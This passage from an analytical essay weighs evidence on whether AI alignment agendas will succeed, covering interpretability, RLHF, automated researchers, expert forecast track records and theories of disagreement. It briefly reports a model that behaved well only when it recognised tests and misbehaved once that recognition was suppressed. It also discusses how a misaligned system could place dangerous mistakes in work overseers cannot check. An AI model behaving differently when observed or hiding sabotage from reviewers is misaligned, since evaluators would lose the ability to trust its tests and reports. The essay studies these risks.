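By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's disappointment with its own progress and everyone else's. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a version that researchers can measure on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. It doesn't want everyone to abandon complete reverse-engineering, which it regards as one bet among several.

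The team's members also think the work has been useful. Autoencoders have helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model planning ahead or pursuing a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his ambitions when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. Wiblin suggests in his summary that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided developers also use other safety methods.

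The clearest practical success described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found the best version by comparing a single pair of prompts. Nanda used the case to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones.

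Some researchers think the ambitious programme was an obvious mistake and that its leaders' prestige kept it going too long. Others worry that the new policy is too cautious, because nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. Both could be partly right, but their disagreement matters less for a risk estimate than the fact that the method that helped with Sonnet 4.5 was far less ambitious than the original agenda. Anyone who had expected interpretability to make deception impossible should have become less hopeful, and anyone who had expected it to produce nothing should have become more hopeful.

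### Human feedback and Safeguarded AI

Human-feedback training is the agenda in the table that came closest to an ordinary success. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard version

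P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50%. If one answer leads by a point, its chance rises to 73%. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with high scores. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 human judgements. Five years later it helped make ChatGPT useful enough for the public.

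Training on human feedback spread because it made products better, so companies had a reason to adopt it whether or not they cared about catastrophic risk. But it relies on people being able to judge the answers. OpenAI wrote in its Superalignment announcement that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its current techniques wouldn't scale to superintelligence. Human feedback may even have increased the risk, since it helped turn language models into products, which brought in money to build stronger ones. Somebody who correctly predicted in 2017 that every major developer would use the method would have had little reason to lower their estimate of extinction risk.

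Safeguarded AI's aim is much closer to Bengio's. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 with £59 million. Under the plan, one AI system checks another's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allows only those with a proof that the risk is below an agreed limit. Bengio joined as scientific director that year, so reports of progress from Safeguarded AI and from LawZero's Scientist AI would not be fully independent of each other.

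### Why the record gives no clean base rate

Four of the five agendas have a recorded outcome. None of the four achieved its larger goal, so by that standard the success rate is 0%. If wide adoption counts as success, human feedback succeeded and the rate is 25%. If leaving behind something useful is enough, the rate is 100%. This range is wider than the one for the drugs in acute-injury research, and it comes from only four cases.

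If alignment agendas achieve their main goal 2% of the time and their outcomes are independent, the chance of four failures in a row is 92%. At a 20% success rate the chance is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. The four failures are therefore strong evidence against a 50% rate, but they favour 2% over 20% by a factor of only 2.25. The choice between those two rates matters because, in the first worked example above, a 2% chance of overall success cut the risk by 0.32 percentage points, and a 20% chance would cut it by 3.2.

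The cases aren't independent, because the same small community produced most of them, and Leike co-led one agenda after years of work on another. They also failed for different reasons. MIRI thought it was running out of time, OpenAI withheld resources, and the DeepMind team found that a method didn't perform as it had hoped. A new agenda with secure funding might avoid OpenAI's problem but still have DeepMind's, so even a much longer list of failures would need to be sorted by cause.

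Vague goals make the counting harder. On Manifold's market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, one trader asked whether "core technical challenges" meant the challenges as Yudkowsky saw them or as OpenAI did, since one might regard as political what the other considered technical. The market's creator chose Yudkowsky's view, and the trader replied that the team might then already have failed, because it was working on a different problem. Superalignment's deadline doesn't arrive until July 2027, and agent foundations and interpretability had no deadline, so supporters of those two agendas can always say that they need more time.

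The choice of cases also distorts the rate, but it is unclear in which direction. People remember agendas with famous founders or large budgets and forget student projects that led nowhere, which makes the record look too good. But the record can also look too bad, because well-known agendas tend to have the most ambitious goals, and modest ones that succeed become ordinary engineering that nobody lists as an alignment agenda any more. Leaving out unfinished work can distort the rate too, as leaving out cancer drugs with unknown outcomes did. Safeguarded AI therefore belongs in the list, though it can't yet count as a success or a failure.

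### Whether AI researchers make the old rates obsolete

Human researchers did nearly all the work on earlier alignment agendas. If AI systems can now do research, the record of those agendas may be a poor guide to how new ones will do. OpenAI's Superalignment team was counting on AI systems to do alignment research, and that idea looks much stronger today than when OpenAI disbanded the team.

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. A prediction of the number of solutions based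 on the usual pace of human mathematicians would have been far too low.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. At least for problems of this kind, this is close to what the Superalignment team wanted to build, and it should raise estimates of how fast such problems can be solved.

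Both results come from problems where researchers can check the answer. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. A model can make thousands of bad attempts at a theorem without doing much harm, because the proof checker rejects them. Even without a checker, mistakes in mathematics can be found quickly, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Anthropic's agents could likewise measure whether a failure had become less common and try something else if it hadn't.

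Nobody can directly measure whether a method will control a system much more capable than any that exists, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as behaviour in tests on current models, which may be misleading. Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment score of 0% but still misbehaved when it was less aware of being tested. Researchers trying to reduce that score would have stopped at 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly describes a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly considers lying. The detector would get an excellent score but miss any model that lied more carefully.

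Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 methods, of which 1% would work on much more capable systems. A test on today's models passes 90% of the methods that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. Then 9 good methods and 99 bad ones pass, so a method that passes has about an 8% chance of working. Ten times as many proposals would yield 90 good methods and 990 bad ones, which is the same share. If a proof checker never passed a bad method, every method that passed would work.

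A second test with the same pass rates would raise the share to 45% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If a model could recognise both tests, the second might add nothing. AI systems that do research can invent better tests as well as better methods, but those tests would then need to be checked. These systems are still worse than human experts at choosing between safety proposals, according to the TASTE test described in the next section.

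Leike has argued that evaluating work is generally easier than doing it, which would let people supervise AI systems doing research that those people couldn't have produced themselves. That seems right for much research. Critics reply that the main risk comes from the work that is hard to check. If 99% of an AI system's research is easy to check, a dangerous mistake is most likely to survive in the other 1%, and a misaligned system would have a reason to put it there.

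Models that can prove hard theorems could still do a lot for agendas that depend on mathematics. They might strengthen the theory behind Scientist AI or find a mistake in it, but checking a proof can't settle whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions. The same limit applies to agent foundations.

AI could also shorten the wait for a solution without improving the odds that it arrives in time. In the fusion section's example, halving the median wait from 20 years to 10 doubles the chance of success within ten years, from 20% to 40%. But if AI also brings the deadline forward to five years, the chance goes back to 20%. For the odds to improve, safety research has to speed up more than AI development does. Steps that depend on people, such as persuading companies to adopt a method, may not speed up at all.

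These results justify revising some parts of an estimate more than others. If AI researchers raise the chance that the agenda in the first worked example works from 10% to 20%, and its chance of being ready in time from 40% to 60%, the expected fall in risk triples, from 0.32 to 0.96 percentage points. The second increase is easier to defend because the new evidence is mostly about how quickly AI can solve well-defined problems.

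We would have better evidence that an agenda will work if methods that automated researchers developed on weak models also worked, without adjustment, on much stronger ones. The Superalignment team studied a related gap between weak and strong models in the only paper it published before disbanding. Before each new generation of models arrives, researchers could write down which methods they expect to carry over, then count how often they were right. After several generations, they would have a success rate based on more than four cases, though for a much narrower claim than "alignment will be solved".

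## How well experts judge research before it is tested

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have already tried the kind of scorecard suggested above for alignment methods. They recorded their predictions for experiments, which were later compared with the results. Some researchers were far too optimistic, while others predicted fairly well.

Many of these studies measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score did worse than someone with no opinion.

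### Cancer experiments

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the replications of six prominent experiments on tumours in mice. Other laboratories were about to run the replications for the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. The forecasters could read the original paper and the replication plan. They estimated the probability that the replication would find a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) in the same direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as in the original experiment.

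The experts typically gave a 75% chance of a significant result and a 50% chance of an effect as large as the original. Five replications had reported results by the time of the paper, and all five failed on both counts. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for the size of the effect. (The 75% must be a median or a rounded figure, because a mean of exactly 75% would give a score of at least 0.56.)

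Experts were no better at predicting significance when they knew the topic. They scored 0.61 on experiments close to their own research and 0.52 on the others (lower is better), a borderline difference that could be due to chance. More confident experts were also less accurate. On the three experiments that both groups judged, experts predicted significance better than trainees, scoring 0.43 against 0.51, and experts with more influential publication records did better still. But because every replication failed, anyone who was generally pessimistic would have scored well. The study therefore can't show whether experts can tell sound experiments from unsound ones.

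Critics called two of the replications uninterpretable, and many observers thought two others supported the original biological claims even though those replications missed both targets. Some experts may have been forecasting whether the biology was right rather than whether a particular laboratory could reproduce a particular result. If so, they should have been more hopeful about the two supported claims than about the one that observers considered refuted, but Benjamin and colleagues found no consistent pattern like this.

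The project's organisers also found the experiments much harder to repeat than they had expected. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but managed 50 from 23 (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas worth testing in patients. They conclude that many of the findings it selects don't hold up, but that nobody knows how often it is right to reject an idea. Studies of expert judgement in AI safety will have the same gap if only the agendas that experts like are seriously tested.

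### Forecasts about one's own trial

A researcher who promotes a new agenda is usually judging their own work. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead investigators of newly registered clinical trials how likely their own trials were to show a significant benefit on the main measure, recruit all the patients planned, and finish on time. About one in six of those invited replied, 740 in total. Results were available for 104 trials on benefit, 281 on recruitment and 536 on timing.

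| Prediction | Typical forecast | How often it happened | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer replication is significant | 75% | 0 of 5 | 0.55 |
| Cancer replication finds as large an effect | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Own trial gets a positive result | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Own trial recruits enough patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Own trial finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about everything, but they were much worse at predicting timing than at predicting whether the treatment would work. Someone who gave every trial a 27% chance of finishing on time, the rate for thousands of other trials, would have had a Brier score of 0.14 on timing. The standard was strict, since a trial that finished a day late or one patient short counted as a failure. Some investigators may also have given hopeful answers to project confidence. Proponents of an AI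 safety agenda have the same motive, so anyone listening to them has to allow for it.

Investigators' optimism about the treatment did carry some information. The published percentages imply that they gave better than even odds to 34 of the 45 trials that succeeded and to 27 of the 59 that didn't. The likelihood ratio of such a forecast is 76% divided by 46%, or about 1.65. For timing, investigators had expected to finish on time in roughly 83% of the trials that did and 79% of those that finished late. That ratio is less than 1.1, so an investigator's expectation of finishing on time was almost no evidence that the trial would. Bengio's expectation that Scientist AI will take "a reasonable number of years" is the same kind of forecast.

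### Where forecasters did better

Psychologists and economists have used prediction markets to forecast whether studies will replicate. Researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a market for psychology in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). Camerer, Dreber and colleagues ran one for laboratory economics in 2016 and another in 2018 for social science experiments published in Nature and Science.

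| Market | Studies with results | Average market forecast | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 55% | 39% |
| Economics | 18 | 75% | 61% |
| Social science in Nature and Science | 21 | 63% | 62% |

Two of the three markets overestimated the replication rate by about 15 percentage points, a much smaller error than the cancer experts made. The markets were also fairly good at distinguishing studies that would replicate from those that wouldn't. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects in *Predicting replicability* and found that, if a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. It isn't clear that trading itself improves the forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues note that economists who simply stated their forecasts were more accurate than the market on the same studies, while psychologists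 who did so were less accurate.

The most encouraging result comes from *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. They paid thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as higher pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict how hard people would work under 15 others. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank and citations made no difference to accuracy.

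### What separates good forecasts from bad ones

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers' attachment to their own ideas explains the bad forecasts. The cancer experts were judging other people's experiments, yet their forecasts were further from the truth than the trial investigators' were, though with only five results that may be bad luck. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of three neurology trials, which didn't find that researchers involved in the trials were more hopeful about the treatments than outside experts. Outsiders who work in the same field may share much of an insider's optimism, so asking a proponent's colleagues for a second opinion won't necessarily correct it.

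Averaging has the same weakness, because it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. DellaVigna and Pope's average did so well because some experts' overestimates cancelled others' underestimates. But the cancer experts' average forecast put the chance of significant results well above 50%, and no significant results came. Averaging a poll of alignment researchers would cancel out individual errors, but if most of them overestimate how well results on small models carry over to large ones, the average will too.

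Experts can also be good at ranking ideas but bad at estimating how likely each is to succeed. For a randomly chosen pair of clinical trials, one successful and one unsuccessful, there is a 76% chance that investigators gave the successful one the higher forecast. Yet on average their probabilities scored no better than a forecast of 50% for every trial. A funder choosing between two agendas mostly needs the ranking, but someone revising a risk estimate needs the probability, which is harder to judge. Ranking may not take much expertise, since DellaVigna and Pope found that non-experts ranked the incentives about as well as academics did.

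Forecasters probably also benefit from knowing similar results. DellaVigna and Pope's experts knew three results from the experiment they were predicting, and psychologists had seen many earlier replications fail. Benjamin and colleagues argue that judgement tends to improve when people give numerical forecasts and then get quick, unambiguous feedback. Alignment researchers can get such feedback only about current models.

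### Judging AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can predict which safety proposals experienced researchers will prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, based on real projects meant to take one or two people about four months. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

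Overall, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements made after discussion by researchers who said they were strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. A more conventional method of estimating this, which works for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

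The 77% therefore describes pairs that the test's designers chose because the answer seemed clear. The 53% is a better guide to how far to trust one researcher's opinion of a new proposal. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

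Disagreement also limits how accurate the researchers can be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally good judges each pick it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

a² + (1 − a)².

For this to equal 53%, a must be about 62%, and for it to equal 77%, a must be about 87%. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy is lower than these figures. Two people who share a false belief about AI could agree on every proposal and be wrong every time. The gain from selecting confident judgements may therefore be partly due to shared mistakes, especially since greater confidence went with worse forecasts among the cancer researchers.

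The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs at its highest reasoning setting, but on only 48% at a low one. The others did about as well as chance. The order in which models saw the two proposals affected their choices. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

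Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. One correctly calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. The models couldn't search the web or debate with one another. Researchers and models might both do better with more time and better tools.

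A larger problem for estimating AI risk is that the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. A model could score poorly because it judges proposals worse than the experts do, or because it is right where they are wrong. The models' low scores are therefore only weak evidence that they can't tell good research from bad.

Two earlier studies suggest that human experts have trouble judging AI research before it is tested. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked experts in natural language processing and a specially trained AI system which of two published ideas had performed better in experiments. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, and the AI system 64.4%. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours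 carrying out ideas from either experts or an AI model. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas as proposals, but once there were results to review, the scores of those ideas fell much further than those of the experts' ideas, and the advantage disappeared. TASTE's proposals were also written by an AI model, so some of the ones the researchers liked might have disappointed them once tested.

### When a proponent says 60%

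Suppose the proponent of a new safety agenda says it has a 60% chance of working. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the things they call 60% likely happen, so a listener should start by checking how the proponent's earlier forecasts turned out.

Suppose the proponent once made forecasts about 100 research projects, 40 of which succeeded. They gave a 60% chance to 50 of the projects, 30 of which succeeded, and a lower chance to the rest. Their calibration at 60% is therefore perfect. If they also give the new agenda a 60% chance, and it is the same sort of project, the listener should believe them.

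But 40% of those earlier projects succeeded, and the listener may think that safety agendas are harder. The agenda in the first worked example above had a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1:9. The proponent gave a 60% chance of success to 75% of the past projects that succeeded and 33% of those that failed, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.25:9, or a 20% chance. This assumes that the proponent can spot good safety agendas as well as they spotted good projects in the past. The last column of the table shows how the result changes with the proponent's record.

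| Successes they called 60% likely (of 40) | Failures they called 60% likely (of 60) | Share of their 60% forecasts that came true | Likelihood ratio | What to infer about an agenda that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 91% | 15 | 63% |
| 30 | 20 | 60% | 2.25 | 20% |
| 30 | 45 | 40% | 1 | 10% |

The proponent in the bottom row is as enthusiastic about research that fails as about research that succeeds, so the listener learns nothing from that enthusiasm. The proponent in the top row has been too cautious in the past, so the listener ends up slightly more hopeful than they are.

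With the other numbers from the first example, an agenda with a 60% chance of working would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.92 percentage points, one with a 20% chance by 0.64, and one with a 10% chance by 0.32. A proponent whose good calibration record comes from easier problems could therefore say 60% when the chance is really 20%, and taking that number at face value would triple the estimated benefit.

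No alignment researcher has 100 forecasts like these to check, and a short record can mislead. A proponent whose 60% forecasts come true only 30% of the time would still have about a 16% chance of getting at least three out of five right. If a proponent has no record, the listener can use the record of a similar group. Using the clinical trial investigators' ratio of 1.65 would raise the chance that the agenda works from 10% to about 15.5%, and the expected fall in risk from 0.32 to 0.5 points.

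Even that may be too generous, because nearly every agenda has a founder who thinks it will probably work. If the 10% came from past agendas whose founders all thought so, it already accounts for their enthusiasm, and one more enthusiastic founder is no reason to raise it. A researcher who gave their last three agendas a 10% chance each and gives the new one 60% provides much better evidence than one who gave all four 60%.

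## How much weight to give an expert's stated probability

Few experts on AI safety have a long record of forecasts, so a listener usually has to decide how far to trust them without one. Philosophers have studied the more general question of what to believe after learning that a thoughtful person disagrees. Their answers are easiest to compare on a single case, in which a listener gives a new safety agenda a 10% chance of working. An expert who also used to say 10% has spent eight months on mathematics that the listener hasn't seen, and now says 60%. People who heard about Bengio's optimism between January and July 2026 were in roughly this position, although he never gave a number.

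### Theories of disagreement

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at thinking it through. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts from the purest case, in which they also have the same prior.

In David Christensen's best-known example, from his 2007 paper *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News*, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less sure of their own answer and take the other's about as seriously. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, because that answer is what they disagree about. But if one friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can reject it by common sense.

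Adam Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also from 2007. On this view, when peers disagree, each should think they are as likely to be right as they would have said before looking at the question. Suppose two peers judge a hundred close races, with no photographs to check, and disagree about twenty. If one ignores this rule and assumes that the other made most of the mistakes, he will conclude that he is the better judge, though he has learned only that they disagree.

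The expert with the unseen mathematics has more evidence than the listener, so the two aren't peers. Splitting the difference at 35% would treat the listener as someone who had read the proof and found it unimpressive. Elga has a separate rule for a "guru", an adviser whose reasoning the listener trusts completely. The listener should believe what the guru would believe if the guru also had the listener's evidence. Under this rule, a listener who knows nothing relevant that the expert doesn't should adopt the expert's 60%.

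But the listener may know how hopeful the founders of failed agendas were, and may doubt that the expert would give this enough weight. The expert is then no longer a guru, and the listener has to estimate how often someone in the expert's position turns out to be right. The previous section's figure of 15.5%, based on the record of clinical trial investigators, is one such estimate. Christensen's restriction applies here too. The listener can consider the expert's stake in the agenda, or the fact that nobody has checked the proof, but can't argue that the mathematics must be wrong because alignment is too hard.

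Thomas Kelly thinks that views like these give too much weight to opinions and too little to what the evidence supports. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines two people who study evidence that supports a probability of 30%, but misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they both settle on 80%, and it seems odd to call that reasonable when the evidence they share points the other way. Kelly wants people to weigh the original evidence together with the fact that others read it as they did. Someone who reasoned well may then change their estimate less than someone who reasoned badly. This is hard to apply in practice, because the person who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure.

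Kelly's view doesn't justify ignoring the expert, because the listener hasn't seen the mathematics and the expert's word is most of the evidence available. His view and Elga's give different answers only once the proof is public. Suppose one mathematician then reports a gap in it and an equally good colleague thinks there isn't one. Elga's view is that neither should be confident, while Kelly's allows the mathematician who reported the gap to stay fairly confident if it is real. Kelly's view suits this kind of dispute better than a dispute over the future, because mathematicians can settle who was right by rechecking the algebra. It is little help to listeners who can't follow the proof.

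Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, took deference much further. He argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, and that on most subjects experts are so clearly better judges than the rest of us that we should give our own impressions almost no weight. In his main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because over thousands of such trees, averaging their estimates would produce smaller errors on average than always siding with Adam or always siding with Beatrice. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should therefore say 60% too.

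He also discusses people who think they have powerful private evidence. Most who expect it to overturn a consensus are wrong, he says, so they should forecast what other experts would think after seeing it. The listener can make the same forecast. Suppose there is a 25% chance that other alignment researchers would go from 10% to 40% after reading the mathematics, and a 75% chance that they would drop to 8%. The listener should then say

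25% × 40% + 75% × 8% = 16%.

Lewis suggests testing private evidence by publishing it and seeing whether other experts change their views. Someone then has to decide which experts count. He notes that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have ruled out a bomb vastly more powerful than any then in use, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Similarly, a theorem about honest predictors could fall within the expertise of statisticians, people who train large models, or alignment researchers, and these groups might well disagree about it.

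Lewis's best-known opponent was Yudkowsky, whose book *Inadequate Equilibria* came out the same month. A LessWrong reader of Lewis's essay noted that the book's target was broader than Lewis's strong version. Yudkowsky argued that outsiders can sometimes see that an institution is wrong, especially when nobody inside it gains by being right. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. He wanted people to test their own judgement with bets and experiments rather than assume it was average. Lewis answered that the successful contrarians he knew of were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

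Under Yudkowsky's approach, someone told about the unseen proof would ask who would notice a mistake in it. Hardly anyone could before publication, but afterward a critic could gain a reputation by finding one. Lewis and Yudkowsky would therefore both learn more from the months after July than from the January announcement, though Lewis would watch the experts and Yudkowsky would follow the argument.

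### Whether to use risk probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted model, or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

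Insurers can use past accidents to estimate risk because next year's drivers resemble last year's. There is no comparable record for losing control of a superintelligent AI. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which nobody can model that way. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

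Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is about forecasters' records. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, and few questions are about events that rare. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

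This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between 1% and one in a million, but it matters much less for larger probabilities. If the true probability is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% needs about 40 independent questions to have a 95% chance of beating one who says 20%. However, it is hard to find 40 questions that resemble AI catastrophe.

The best reply is that people who make decisions about AI use probabilities even if they don't write them down. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, made this point to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who debate the risk in Congress assume it is large enough to discuss, but they seldom say how large they think it is. Publishing estimates lets others see where they disagree. Suppose a safety rule does as much harm as a 1% risk of catastrophe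 and would cut the existing risk by a fifth. The rule is worth having only if the existing risk is above 5%, so a government that rejects it because the harm outweighs the benefit is acting as if the risk is below 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that their view of restrictions also depends on a forecast, and that a policy meant to work across a range should also work if the risk is high. The objection seems right. But Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that officials find it hard to act on a number with no explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts. Their criticism is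 a good reason for a listener to keep a wide range and ask for explanations, but it doesn't justify leaving an estimate unchanged when relevant news arrives.

### What the track records show

The 2022 tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

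| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Those odds are far too high, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Treating the results as a single surprise gives odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

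The experts were more accurate on some questions but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably.

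The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk were all close to zero, so a listener can't settle the argument over extinction by siding with whoever did best on the first 38 questions. The result also doesn't show that either the more worried or the less worried forecasters are wrong, and more answers will arrive in 2030.

Newer results confirm that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters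 on ordinary questions but also underestimate AI progress. By the end of 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. That summer, top forecasters had given this a 5% chance.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk, since faster progress could also speed up safety research. But those whose low risk estimates rested on AI advancing slowly should have raised them. Forecasters who were right about the technology may also be wrong about what people will do with it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known 2021 scenario for the following five years. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but many of its political and cultural ones, such as the internet splitting into ideological camps, did not. An expert with a good record on AI capabilities therefore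 deserves more trust on whether a method will work than on whether companies will adopt it.

### Three ways to overcount

When the expert finally publishes the mathematics, it is tempting to count it as fresh good news. Suppose the announcement had a likelihood ratio of 3, which took the listener from 10% to 25%. The listener then reads the proof and judges that it, too, deserves a ratio of 3. Using both would give odds of 9 to 9, or 50%. But the expert became hopeful because of the proof. Once the listener has understood it, the optimism adds nothing if

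P(optimism | proof, agenda works) = P(optimism | proof, agenda fails).

The estimate should then stay at 25%. If the listener could follow only part of the proof, the expert's confidence is still evidence about the rest. Giving that evidence an extra likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise the estimate to about 30%. Lewis describes a person's stated probability as a summary of their reasons, so adding the reasons again counts them twice.

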